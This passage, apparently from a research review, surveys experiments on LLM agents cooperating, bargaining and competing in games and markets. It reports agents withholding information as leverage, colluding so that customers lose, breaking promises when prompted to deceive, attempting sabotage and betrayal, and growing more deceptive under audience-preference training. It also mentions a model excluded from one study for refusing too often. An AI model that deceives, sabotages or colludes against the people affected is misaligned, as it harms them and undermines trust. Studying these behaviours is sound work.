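The agents also wrote private notes before acting, and Yadav and colleagues searched these for phrases about withholding, leverage or putting oneself first. Such phrases appeared in only 0.1 percent of o3-mini's notes, from runs where it completed just 27 tasks on average. Another table in the paper gives o3-mini's original response rate as 70.5 percent instead of 94.6. If the lower figure is right, o3-mini answered at least as large a share of requests when the program made them. Overload therefore seems the more likely explanation, although a proper test would limit the program to as many requests as the model makes by itself.

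There is better evidence that o3 withheld information deliberately. The same search found such phrases in 39.3 percent of its notes, including one in which o3 called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip". The notes may not reflect what caused its choices. Bargaining does make some sense if an agent expects the others to bargain. Sending a piece of information once neither helps nor hurts the sender, but over 20 rounds, an agent whose colleagues insist on trades can gain by having something to trade. Ten copies of the same model are likely to share the expectation that the others will bargain, and so they all bargain.

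Even o3 may have had too much to do. It submitted only 44.6 percent of its ready tasks when it had to answer requests itself, but all of them when the program answered for it.

### Changing the instruction, the payoff or the scoreboard

Yadav and colleagues then tried three small changes. One gave the agents explicit instructions to request what they needed, send what others requested and submit immediately. Another paid the sender a \$1,000 bonus per piece, a tenth of the value of a task. A third hid the other agents' revenues. The table gives the number of tasks completed.

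| Model | Original | Explicit instructions | Sharing bonus | Hidden revenues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 161 | 165 | 163 | 162 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 132 | 140 | 126 | 112 |
| o3-mini | 103 | 129 | 123 | 133 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94 | 166 | 137 | 118 |
| GPT-5-mini | 79 | 157 | 137 | 117 |
| o3 | 34 | 63 | 100 | 42 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 12 | 19 | 14 | 25 |

GPT-5-mini doubled its output when given explicit instructions, even though every payoff stayed the same. At least part of its difficulty was therefore in working out what to do next from "cooperate" and "maximize revenue." The bonus worked better for o3, as one would expect of a model that attends to its own payoff. But o3's response rate rose only from 60 to 69 percent, while the share of ready tasks it submitted rose from 45 to 77 percent, so some of the improvement came from work the bonus didn't reward.

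Hiding revenues helped most of the weaker models, perhaps because they no longer compared themselves with the other agents. But Yadav and colleagues also removed public notices and the agents' record of their own earlier thoughts, so the models may instead have benefited from a shorter prompt. The drop for Claude Sonnet 4 could be due to chance, since the results varied widely between runs.

Doubling the group to 20 agents raised the maximum possible number of completed tasks to 400. Gemini-2.5-Pro completed 73 percent of these, o3-mini 47 percent and o3 18 percent, all close to their results in the smaller group. DeepSeek-R1 completed 20 percent, much worse than it had done with ten agents. Yadav and colleagues describe a more general collapse, in which agents stop submitting tasks that are ready. However, their submission figures for 20 agents are just completed tasks divided by 400, so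 they aren't comparable with the submission rates for ten agents.

### Cooperation in a market

Sharing information in the company experiment harms nobody, but in a market, what helps the players may hurt people outside the game. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026) tested agents built on Google's Gemini Pro in two market games.

In the first game, agents bid for shares of a network's capacity. Each pays its bid and receives a share equal to its bid divided by the sum of all bids. With two agents who each value the whole capacity at 2, the equilibrium bid is 0.5. Each then gets half the capacity, worth 1, and keeps 0.5 after paying. If both bid 0.1, each still gets half but keeps 0.9.

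The agents' behavior depended heavily on the prompt. Agents told to maximize their payoff in the current round only settled at the equilibrium, while those told to maximize their total over many rounds changed their bids slowly and cautiously. Agents reached low bids with a third prompt, in which they were told that everyone would gain if all bids fell by the same factor, that low bids were the goal, and that they should match low bids and punish high ones. This result shows that Gemini Pro can carry out a cooperative plan supplied in the prompt, but it is much weaker evidence that the model would produce such a plan itself. Yao and colleagues also plot only three trials with this prompt.

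The second game is a Cournot game, in which firms choose how much to produce and a larger total output lowers the price. Suppose two firms sell each unit at a price of 15 minus their total output. In equilibrium, each produces 5, the price is 5 and each earns 25. If each produces 3.75 instead, the price rises to 7.5 and each earns about 28. Yao and colleagues describe a game in which both agents started at 5. One cut its output to 4 and then to 3.75, and the other followed, reaching 3.75 by the fifth round. The researchers fitted a weight on the other agent's payoff, which equals λ when there are two agents, and found that it rose from 0 to 1.

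This weight didn't reflect a lasting concern for the other firm. As the game approached its end, an agent raised its output to 4.5 and then, in the final round, to 5.25, its selfish best response. An agent that valued its rival's profit for its own sake would have kept its output down even then. In another test, Yao and colleagues made one agent suddenly raise its output. The other retaliated by raising its own, and went back to 3.75 after the first had cut production. The agents behaved as if they held back only because they would face the same rival again.

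The two firms' customers lose from this cooperation because the price rises by half and they get a quarter less of the product. In the bidding game, the network operator's income falls from 1 to 0.2. Yao and colleagues describe the outcome as the best for society, but they count only the agents' payoffs and leave out these losses to the customers and the operator.

Cooperation among the agents also broke down in groups of more than two when each agent saw only the total of everyone's actions, even though that was enough to calculate its payoff. When one of two agents valued the product much more than the other, both abruptly switched to selfish best responses.

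### Hundreds of agents with written strategies

Asking a model for every move takes a lot of computation in large groups. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) instead had each model describe a strategy in words before the game and then turn it into a program that played. Someone deploying such an agent could read its program first and reject it if it was dangerous.

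Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini each wrote 512 "collective" and 512 "selfish" strategies for each of three games. The prompts described the desired strategy with one of those words or a close synonym, such as "altruistic" or "opportunistic". Each game lasts 20 rounds, and agents see only how many players cooperated in the previous round, not which ones.

One of the games is a public-goods game. A player can keep 1 or contribute it, and the game doubles all contributions and divides them equally among everyone. In a group of four, contributing 1 brings back 0.5. In a group of 64, it brings back about 0.03. With $n$ players, contributing is therefore worthwhile only for an agent with

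$$\lambda \geq \frac{n}{2} - 1$$

This is 1 in a group of four and 31 in a group of 64. Because λ applies to the others' average, the weight on each other player only has to rise from a third to about half of the agent's weight on itself.

Willis and colleagues ran each strategy against every possible sequence of moves by three opponents over seven rounds, so that the comparison would not depend on particular partners. In the public-goods game, the average cooperation rate with the collective prompt was 68 percent for Claude, 67 percent for GPT and 39 percent for Gemini. With the selfish prompt, which differed by one word, the rates were 8, 9 and 14 percent, although the payoffs were the same.

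The same word also led to different strategies in different models. Claude's and GPT's collective strategies were most like a rule of cooperating if at least one of the three others cooperated in the last round, while Gemini's were most like a rule of cooperating only if all three did. Users who ask different models for a public-spirited assistant could therefore get quite different behavior.

Willis and colleagues then mixed collective and selfish strategies from the same model in one group. In the public-goods game, total payoffs for Claude and GPT dropped sharply when around 40 percent of the strategies were collective. Gemini did fairly well even when all the strategies were selfish, because many of them cooperated until close to the end. Collective strategies could also cooperate too much. In a game where the group avoids a disaster if half its members contribute, further contributions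 are wasted, and groups did best when about half their members had collective strategies.

Finally, the researchers simulated 512 users who each choose a model and an attitude for their assistant. From time to time, a user compares payoffs with another and is more likely to copy that user's choice if the other earned more. The table shows the state of the population after 2,000 generations. Efficiency is the total payoff on a scale from 0 percent (the worst possible outcome) to 100 percent (the best).

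| Game | Efficiency, groups of 4 | Efficiency, groups of 64 | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% | 40% | 11% |
| Avoiding a disaster | 57% | 23% | 18% | 9% |
| Shared resource | 91% | 15% | 56% | 19% |

Group size matters partly because small groups are more likely to contain only collective users. Selfish users do better than collective ones in the same group, but collective users do very well in a group of their own. If half the population is collective, one in 16 random groups of four contains only collective users. For groups of 64, the chance is practically zero, so users in large groups hardly ever see how well they would do if everyone cooperated.

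The models wrote the strategies, but the researchers chose the rule by which users imitate one another. Real users might stay with a familiar product or care about more than payoffs. The agents also couldn't talk, build reputations or revise their programs during a game. Changing how strongly users respond to payoffs changed the numerical results, but larger groups were still at greater risk of bad outcomes.

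### When the prompt asks for deception

Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, varied both the instructions and the game, using the small model Gemma-3-12B. They told neutral agents to maximize their own payoff, benevolent agents not to deceive or exploit others, and deceptive agents to mislead others for their own benefit. The agents could send each other messages in a 30-round prisoner's dilemma where one move in ten flipped by accident. Neutral agents broke about 1 percent of their promises to cooperate, benevolent agents broke none, and deceptive agents broke 84 percent.

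Models lie more when their prompts tell them to, but the payoff from lying depends on the game. In the prisoner's dilemma, a partner can respond to broken promises by defecting, and both then earn little. Honest agents can use messages to explain an accidental defection. When neutral agents could send messages, their chance of returning to cooperation after both had defected rose from 9 to 22 percent.

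Lying was much more rewarding in a four-player game similar to Clean Up, where the other players can't stop a liar from harvesting without letting the orchard decline for themselves too. With one deceptive agent and three benevolent ones, allowing messages raised the deceptive agent's payoff per round from 3.76 to 7.13 and lowered each benevolent agent's from 2.14 to 1.38. The group's total still rose from 10.2 to 11.3.

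Deception was also less rewarding when agents could inspect one another. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, had the model Kimi-K2 write programs to play a repeated prisoner's dilemma and Coins. After each match, an agent could read its opponent's program and rewrite its own. Agents told to deceive tried to exploit their opponents most often and were the only ones to use feints, but they didn't earn substantially more than their opponents in either game. This may be because an opponent that can read a program can prepare for its tricks.

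### Unfamiliar partners

Many of these experiments pair a model with copies of itself. The copies may cooperate because they reason alike, or fail together because they share a flaw. The 2024 Concordia contest instead tested agents with held-out partners, as Melting Pot does. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* describes five kinds of text-based situation, including friends with different tastes choosing a pub, merchants haggling over fruit, and workers deciding whether to strike.

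All 25 teams had to use the same model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters. They competed by writing code around it, for example to give it a memory or have it reason in steps. The organizers then placed each agent in unfamiliar scenarios, most of which rewarded cooperation, though some included partners that would exploit it.

The agents averaged 0.43 on a scale from 0 (the lowest possible score) to 1 (the highest). Only five were significantly better than a simple baseline agent. Expected scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower in scenarios that called for skills such as persuasion, negotiation or discouraging antisocial behavior. Several teams reported much better results on the public scenarios than on the hidden ones, so they had probably tuned their agents to the partners they knew. Gemma 2 is far weaker than the models of late 2026, so its average score is a poor guide to what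 those models could achieve.

### Matching a group's average but not its members

If language models behaved as people do, researchers could use them to predict how people would respond to new payoffs. Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026), in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, tested this by using language models to repeat a large experiment first run with people. In one version, 625 agents on a grid each played a prisoner's dilemma with their four neighbors in every round. Two cooperators got 7 each. A player who defected against a cooperator got 10, and the cooperator got 0. Two defectors also got 0. The prompt called the two moves "green" and "brown" to make the model less likely to recognize the game.

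This version includes a neutral case, in which a player facing a defector gets 0 whatever it does, but cooperating gives the defector 10. A player that puts any positive weight λ on the other player's payoff should therefore cooperate with a defector, but should cooperate with a cooperator only if λ is at least 3/7. People often do the opposite and reward those who cooperated, which a fixed λ can't explain.

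Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues tried nine open-weight models, whose cooperation rates differed widely. They chose a version of Llama 4 for the main comparison because its average was closest to that of people. The Llama agents' cooperation fell at first and then leveled off, as it did in the human experiment. On the grid, people cooperated 37 percent of the time and the Llama agents 29 percent. Some of this agreement comes from selecting the closest match out of nine models.

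Individual cooperation rates usually varied more among people than among the Llama agents. On the grid, the standard deviation was 17 percentage points for people and 7 for the agents. When neighbors changed at random every round, it was 21 for people and 5 for the agents. The spread was similar only on an irregular network, where some players had many more neighbors than others. After defecting on the grid, agents also responded to having more cooperative neighbors in the opposite way from people. Replacing a fifth of the agents with players that chose their moves at random brought the spread closer to the human one in most conditions, but it didn't make the agents respond to their neighbors as people did.

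Someone using such agents to test a policy could be misled even if the agents' average behavior matched that of people. For example, a fine for defecting might work on agents that all behave alike but fail among people, because a few people defect whatever happens.

*M3-BENCH* (Xie, Shi et al., 2026) compared 11 models with 50 people in 24 mixed-motive games. The best models got better outcomes than people, but people's actions, reasoning and messages were more consistent with one another. Some models that reason at length communicated poorly. In the hardest games, GPT-5 pro scored 92 out of 100 for its reasoning but 67 for its messages. Another language model assigned both scores, so they depend partly on how that model rates reasoning and communication.

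### Rivalry for a paid post

Competition can arise in an otherwise cooperative group when all members want something that only one can have. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) studies this in a public-goods game played by five copies of the same model. Each agent gets 20 tokens per round and decides how many to put into a common pool. The game multiplies the pool by 1.6 and divides it equally, so an agent gets back only 0.32 tokens for each token it contributes. Every five rounds, the agents elect a manager who can punish or reward the others. The agents can also send one another private messages.

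Seyedin and colleagues compared an unpaid manager with one who receives 5 extra tokens per round. The salary gives agents a reason to compete for the post and leaves the other rules unchanged. The researchers counted private deals, such as offers of favors in return for votes. Deals per 100 agent turns rose from 12 to 26 with Qwen Plus and from 20 to about 24 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3 and Grok 3 made no deals without the salary but made some with it. GPT-4o made none either way.

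The comparison changes one payoff at a time, which makes it one of the more direct tests of rivalry. But a deal is not necessarily a lie or an act of sabotage, and the smaller changes, such as Claude's increase from 20 to 24, are weak evidence because they may be chance. Results can vary widely under the same settings. In two sets of runs with no manager and no messages, Gemini contributed something in 96 percent of turns in one set and 55.5 percent in the other.

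Honesty also varied when agents were not competing for pay. Giving a manager the power to punish raised Qwen's cooperation rate from zero to between 56 and 76 percent, but the model still broke 13 to 33 percent of its promises. Seyedin and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which Ying and colleagues tested six model families in bidding games and found that deception emerged and persisted under competitive pressure.

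### Late-2026 models that play to win

In *Fig*, Gu, Wang and Ouporov (2026) tested more recent models. Fig is a system that takes a description of a behavior, such as sabotage, and builds games in which that behavior could be useful. It can change the rules and payoffs, the opponents' behavior or the information the tested model receives. Gu and colleagues prompted five models to "play to win" in these games: DeepSeek V4 Pro, Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-5.6 Sol, Grok 4.7 and Qwen3.8 Max Prime. They did not test Claude because it refused too often.

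In a mixed-motive game, "win" could mean either earning as much as possible (λ = 0) or finishing ahead of everyone else (λ = −1). Even with this prompt, the models tried to cooperate in 80 percent of the episodes Fig designed to invite cooperation. In episodes designed for other behaviors, they attempted deception 55 percent of the time, betrayal 50 percent and sabotage 43 percent. An attempt is any step toward the behavior, including one that fails. These rates measure what the models do when an opportunity is readily available, not how often they would deceive or sabotage someone in ordinary use.

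Gu and colleagues could also compare the altered version of some games with the original. The table shows the change in the share of episodes with an attempt.

| Behavior | Games compared | Change in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a loophole | 7 | +20.0 | 1.1 to 44.4 |
| Sabotage | 10 | +16.0 | 2.0 to 32.0 |
| Cooperation | 16 | +14.7 | −2.7 to 35.1 |
| Betrayal | 8 | +9.4 | −15.2 to 31.9 |
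| Deception | 12 | +5.9 | −4.5 to 17.6 |

Models attempted sabotage and exploitation more often in games altered to encourage those behaviors, though the intervals are wide. The evidence for changes in cooperation, betrayal and deception is weaker, because the intervals for those changes include zero. Another language model judged most of the episodes. In a check of 57 episodes from existing games, it agreed with a human reviewer 86 percent of the time, about as often as two reviewers agreed with each other.

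Other players' behavior can make deception worthwhile. In a five-round public-goods game, Gu and colleagues changed the other players so that they contributed more after two high contributions from the tested model. This let a model contribute generously at first, wait for the others to follow, and then keep its own money. Attempts to mislead the others this way rose from 2 in 12 episodes to 8 in 12.

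Nearly all the altered games change several things at once, so the figures don't isolate the effect of rivalry. A game that encourages sabotage may have a new payoff for blocking someone, a more trusting opponent and a different briefing. A cleaner test would keep the same rules, opponents and wording and change only how much a player gains when another loses, as Tampuu and colleagues did with the reward for scoring in Pong.

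## How far the results carry over to assistants

Most of the evidence comes from small games in which researchers set the payoffs and often programmed the partners too. People who build assistants need to know whether the objective or model that did best in such a game would also do best in an office, a home or a market.

In a made-up example, objective A leaves a bystander 2 points better off than objective B in tight spaces, but 0.5 points worse off everywhere else because it makes the assistant hesitate. If half the layouts in a benchmark are tight, the bystander is better off under A by an average of 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 points. In a building where only one situation in ten is tight, the bystander is worse off under A by an average of 0.25 points. The ranking flips when tight spaces make up less than a fifth of situations, even though A and B have the same effects in each kind of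 space in the benchmark and the building.

A mechanism, such as an agent blocking a doorway because this saves it a step, should appear wherever the same conditions occur. A ranking of two objectives carries over only if the combined effect of all the mechanisms still favors the same objective. A numerical rate, such as the 96 percent of Disempower-Grid layouts in which one assistant disempowered the bystander, carries over only if the situations are also equally common and the effects equally large.

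Assistants' work differs from most of these games in ways that could upset a ranking:

- The designers of a game write down everyone's reward, but an assistant has to work out what a person wants.
- Partners in a game usually follow a fixed policy or a known learning method. People change their habits, complain and look for tricks.
- Players usually have equal standing, but an assistant works for one party, its principal, and deals with others on that party's behalf.
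- A game's score covers one episode. An assistant's effects may arrive months later, or in places where neither it nor its user will see them.

### Sharing a reward without knowing it

An assistance game is a model of the first difference. It is a Markov game in which a person and an assistant share one reward function, but only the person knows the goal, written θ. Both policies aim to maximize

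$$J(\pi_H, \pi_R) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{t-1} R(s_t, a_t^H, a_t^R; \theta)\right]$$

where $H$ is the person and $R$ in the superscripts is the assistant. The assistant chooses its actions from the history of states and actions, which contains clues about θ. The payoffs are fully cooperative, so anything that goes wrong comes from what the assistant doesn't know or hasn't learned.

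Suppose an assistant thinks a wall has a 40 percent chance of needing another row. A correct block earns 1 and a wrong one −1, so placing a block now has an expected reward of 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2. If watching the person for one step would show whether the row is needed, the assistant can wait and place the block only if it is. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, this has an expected reward of 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. The best policy is therefore to watch first, even without a separate reward for caution.

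Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, created a game in which a person and an assistant build a house together in a world based on the video game Minecraft, and only the person knows what the house should look like. The pair earns 1 point for each correct placement or removal of a block and loses 1 for each wrong one. The game has more than $10^{400}$ possible goals, whereas earlier researchers had solved such games only with fewer than 20.

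An assistant trained with PPO hardly helped, because the shared reward gave it only a noisy signal about its own actions. Early in training, the assistant didn't know the goal, so placing blocks tended to lose reward. This was the clearest pattern in the signal, so the assistant learned to build almost nothing.

Laidlaw and colleagues also tried rewarding the PPO assistant only for its own blocks, a remedy similar to the one that helped in Clean Up. Credit assignment was difficult here too, but the remedy mostly did not help. Laidlaw and colleagues also warn that it could be dangerous, because an assistant rewarded only for its own blocks has an incentive to stop the person from placing any.

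| Assistant | House completed | Person's building actions | Built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO, shared reward | 72.4% | 200 | 2.2% |
| PPO, own blocks only | 74.0% | 200 | 3.5% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

AssistanceZero separates guessing the goal from choosing an action. It extends AlphaZero, a program that mastered Go and chess by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. AlphaZero can search because it knows the rules of the game. In an assistance game, the next state depends on what the person does and the reward depends on the hidden goal, so the network has to predict both. Training works as follows:

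1. The assistant builds houses with a simulated person. At each step, its network estimates which block belongs in each place and what the person will do next, and the search uses these estimates to compare the assistant's options.
2. The training algorithm then adjusts the network to predict the true goal, the person's actual actions and the later rewards more accurately, and to favor the actions that the search chose.
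3. The assistant builds more houses with the improved network, and the cycle repeats.

For the results to carry over, the simulated person has to resemble a real one. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people building houses and compared them with eight simulated builders. After three minutes, the people had completed 25 percent of a house, while two simulated builders trained purely to maximize reward had completed about 80 percent. Builders that only imitated the recordings were too slow because their small errors added up. Combining imitation with search gave the closest match, with 26 percent completed after three minutes. In other experiments, a partner that simply maximizes its reward or follows a route planner may therefore be a poor substitute for a person.

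In the final test, real players each built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant trained to imitate a human helper, and with an expert human, in random order. On a five-point scale, they rated the helpfulness of the imitating assistant 1.7, AssistanceZero 3.1 and the expert 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. The two assistants had ranked in the same order with simulated people, where AssistanceZero saved 66 of 245 actions and the imitating assistant only 4.

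That is good evidence that the results carry over from a simulated partner to a real one in the same task. But the researchers chose the house, so the participants' goal was clear and never changed, and there were no neighbors. An assistance game makes the assistant share the user's reward, including any indifference to others. If the user doesn't mind blocking a neighbor's light, an assistant that has learned the user's goal perfectly has no incentive to avoid blocking it.

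### New preferences and changing goals

Care robots have to work with people they have never met. *Assistax* (Hinckeldey, Fosong and colleagues, 2026) simulates a robot arm that scratches an itch, brushes teeth, feeds someone, washes an arm or lifts a weak arm. The simulated patients differ in their disabilities and in how much force, speed and repeated touching they like. The robot and the patient share one reward, which includes these preferences.

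Hinckeldey and colleagues first trained 630 patients for each task, pairing each with a robot that they later discarded. They then trained a new robot with only five of them and tested it with the other 625. The robot did significantly worse with the unfamiliar patients, almost entirely because it adapted poorly to their preferences. The gap shrank a lot when the robot trained with more patients, or with five chosen at random.

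In Assistax, both agents observe the preferences whenever these count toward the reward. The robot therefore seems to have struggled to act on preferences it had never trained with, and an assistant that could infer a person's wishes perfectly might still have this problem. Hinckeldey and colleagues deliberately made the test hard by picking the five patients who cared most about speed, so the size of the gap is a poor guide to what would happen in an ordinary care home. The patients also learned by maximizing reward, the method that produced unrealistic builders in Minecraft.

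People also change their minds partway through a task. *ColorGrid* (Risukhin, Rao and colleagues, 2025) tests this with an assistant and a leader that stands in for a person, in a gridworld with blocks of three colors. At any time, picking up blocks of one color earns the pair a reward, while each block of the other two colors brings a penalty of 1. The leader knows the right color, but the assistant has to infer it from what the leader picks up. The right color changes about once every 48 steps.

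The assistant's behavior depended on what a randomly chosen block was worth:

| Reward for the right color | Average value of a random block | What the trained assistant did |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | +0.67 | Collected every color |
| 2 | 0 | Collected the right color more often, with mistakes |
| 1 | −0.33 | Collected nothing |

Risukhin and colleagues call the middle case "neutral", meaning only that guessing neither gains nor loses reward on average. The payoffs are cooperative in all three cases. Even in the middle case, the trained assistant did much worse than a simple script that went for the color the leader had last collected.

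In experiments by Risukhin and colleagues, the penalty for early mistakes was the main thing that stopped the assistant from learning. Changing goals mattered less, as results hardly differed whether the color never changed or changed on up to three steps in four. In a version where both agents knew the right color, they ended with a total reward of about −1 if the full penalty applied from the start, and about 49 if it rose gradually during training. The payoffs were the same by the end, so the difference came from the smaller penalty earlier in training. The comparisons use few training runs, but this difference is large.

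The PPO assistant in Minecraft also learned to do nothing because wrong guesses reduced its reward. The same mechanism appeared in two quite different environments, so it may well carry over to other assistants that learn a person's goal by trial and error. It may matter less for language models, which learn much about what people usually want before being trained to assist.

### Agents that trade for their users

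Language models have already negotiated over real goods. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees each received a \$100 budget and told Claude, the company's model, what they wanted to sell and buy. Agents built on Claude then advertised, bargained and closed deals for a week without consulting the employees. In the market whose deals were carried out, the agents made 186 deals worth just over \$4,000.

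A price negotiation has both cooperative and competitive parts. If a seller would accept \$10 for a lamp and a buyer would pay up to \$20, a sale at any price in between creates a total gain of \$10. Both agents want a deal, but every extra dollar for the seller comes from the buyer.

Anthropic secretly ran four copies of the market. In two of them, it randomly assigned each user's agent to run on Claude Opus 4.5, then its strongest model, or the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The same person made about two more deals with Opus than with Haiku. For the same item, sellers with Opus got \$2.68 more on average, and buyers with Opus paid \$2.45 less. These differences are large relative to the median price of \$12. Part of the price effect could come from Opus finding better trading partners rather than bargaining harder.

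The users hardly noticed these losses. Of the 28 who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 their results with Haiku, which could easily be chance. They rated the fairness of individual deals almost identically, at 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku on a seven-point scale. A company that judged its agents by user satisfaction would have missed the losses, because users don't see the price a better agent would have got.

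In Anthropic's test, telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on how often items sold or at what price. Aggressive sellers got about \$6 more per item, but mostly because they had asked for higher prices. In the public-goods game of Willis and colleagues, by contrast, changing one word in the prompt made a large difference. A player in that game decides alone whether to contribute, while a sale price requires both sides to agree, so the other side can resist an aggressive agent. Anthropic's test could also have missed a small effect, and the company cites a 2025 study by Imas, Lee and Misra in which users' instructions did affect how their agents performed. Still, prompts may matter less in a market than in a simple game.

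In the sequel, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), agents traded books on behalf of employees in six offices. Each employee brought a book to give away and talked to Claude for about five minutes about their taste. Participants had also ranked ten books, and the agents' rankings agreed with theirs on 61 percent of pairs, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. Anthropic found that the market fell short mainly because the agents lacked information about their users, and to a lesser extent because of how they traded.

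Assistants can misunderstand what their principals want, which is a serious problem for anyone applying results from games with known payoffs. Nearly all the language-model experiments told the agent exactly what each outcome was worth, so they left out this kind of error, which was the largest source of loss in the book market. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) also fixes the agent's objective. It compares agents in supply-chain negotiations with the equilibrium of the bargaining game. The comparison can show whether an agent creates value, gives it away to the other side, or destroys it by delaying or by accepting a deal worse than none, but it can't show losses from misunderstanding the principal. *When Agents Shop for You* (2026) cites earlier simulations of consumer markets in which agents overspent and differed widely in skill.

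Project Deal kept people out of the bargaining. People who can talk to an agent directly look for its weaknesses, which a benchmark partner with a fixed policy would never do. According to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026), journalists at the Wall Street Journal talked a selling agent into giving away its whole stock, including a PlayStation 5 and a live fish.

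How much an agent should care about the other side is also unsettled. A seller's agent with λ = 1 toward the buyer would be indifferent to the price, and one with λ = −1 would sacrifice a good deal for the seller to make the buyer's deal worse. Neither is much use to a client. *Les agents IA négocient à votre place* (Loupia, 2026) reports that Anthropic is asking law firms how they defend a client without crushing the other party.

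### Training to win an audience

Agents that compete for customers may do better by misleading them. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two texts, and 20 people simulated by GPT-4o-mini chose the one they preferred. They then trained the model on the winning text. In a second method, called text feedback, El and Zou also trained it to predict what the audience had thought of both texts.

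Another model, GPT-4o, checked the texts for false claims and other harms. The table gives the results for text feedback. A win rate of 50 percent would mean the audience liked the trained model's texts no better than the original's.

| Task | Model | Win rate over the original | Deceptive texts before | Deceptive texts after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
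| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Deception rose in five of the six cases, although the prompts told the models to stay truthful. In one example, the trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material.

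The headline figures overstate the trade-off. The abstract reports a 4.9 percent gain in votes alongside a 22.3 percent rise in disinformation, but the first figure is for Llama and the second is for Qwen. The increases are also relative, so Llama's 14 percent rise in misleading sales pitches is an increase from about 23 to 27 pitches in 1,024. El and Zou repeated the GPT-4o checks three times, which measures how consistent GPT-4o is but not how much the results would vary if they retrained the models.

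The results also depended on the audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people defined by traits such as age and income instead of life stories. Misleading sales pitches and populist rhetoric still increased, by 18 and 19 percent on average. Election disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behavior fell slightly. The increase in misleading pitches is therefore the more reliable finding about deception.

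Human raters preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2 percent, almost the same as the 55.9 percent in simulation. But the raters couldn't examine the products. A customer who is promised a silicone case and receives a plastic one can return it and leave a bad review, and a seller's agent trained on such delayed reactions might learn to describe products more accurately. El and Zou also suggest that real users could penalize fabrications because they know things that the texts leave out.

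It also isn't clear that competition caused the deception. The two texts competed for the same audience, and one could win only if the other lost, but a model trained on how much a single pitch impressed people might learn to exaggerate just as much. In both cases, the model's reward leaves out the customer's later disappointment (λ = 0 toward the customer). Isolating the effect of competition would require training a second model with the same audience and no opponent.

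### Whether a language model has anything at stake

El and Zou's simulated customers raise the question of whether language models can stand in for people. *Same Method, Different Task* (Downes, Milletich and Hirst, 2026) argues that success at predicting text doesn't justify conclusions about social life. It starts from the "bitter lesson", the computer scientist Richard Sutton's observation that general methods with a lot of computing power tend to beat hand-built expertise. In Sutton's examples, both methods had the same task. For instance, chess programs that use hand-written rules and those that rely on search are both built to win. Social scientists changed the task when they replaced hand-built agents, which had interests, with models trained to predict text.

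A predictor has nothing to gain or lose from the events it predicts. Cooperation is only a problem for someone who could do better by letting the others down, so Downes and colleagues think a language model can describe cooperation fluently without ever having faced that problem. They accept simulations as evidence about how opinions, conventions or fashions spread, where people mostly pass things on, but not about how people bargain, punish or share a resource, unless the agents have something at stake. They also cite 2026 work in which simulated users talked like people but made the wrong decisions when it mattered.

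Their own experiment gives the argument little support. They put 540 agents from three model families in groups of four that drew on a common store for eight periods. In one condition, each agent started with a reserve of 50 units, paid 20 per period and dropped out if the reserve ran out, so it had to take at least 13.75 per period on average to last all eight periods. This condition changed the strategies of Llama 4 Maverick and Amazon Nova Pro but not those of Claude Sonnet 4.6. No agent in any condition chose to take the maximum regardless of what the others did. In the condition with reserves, 22 to 32 percent of each family's agents went bankrupt.

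But Downes and colleagues point out that the game contained no dilemma. The program granted every request in full and the store could never collapse, so taking more harmed nobody. The agents acted on the dilemma that the prompt seemed to describe. A person who read the same description might also have held back, though probably not to the point of bankruptcy.

The argument is stronger against using language models to predict people than against using games to study assistants, because in the second case the assistant's own behavior is what matters. If an assistant shares information because its training text was full of cooperative people, its user's colleagues still get the information. The lack of stakes matters for assistants for a different reason: an agent that follows the script suggested by its prompt may behave quite differently if a new prompt suggests another one.

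### What small experiments can isolate

Two assistants can treat people equally well for different reasons and then behave differently when circumstances change. Perrault and Wilder (2026), in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, propose finding the reason by varying an agent's incentives and information. An agent may value another's success for its own sake (λ above zero), or it may help because it expects something in return. They suggest four kinds of test:

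- Change how useful cooperation is to the agent, for example by making its choices public, and leave everything about the partner the same. If the agent becomes more helpful, it was helping at least partly for the return.
- Let the agent give the partner something with little practical use, such as a task the partner prefers. An agent that still makes the sacrifice probably cares about the partner.
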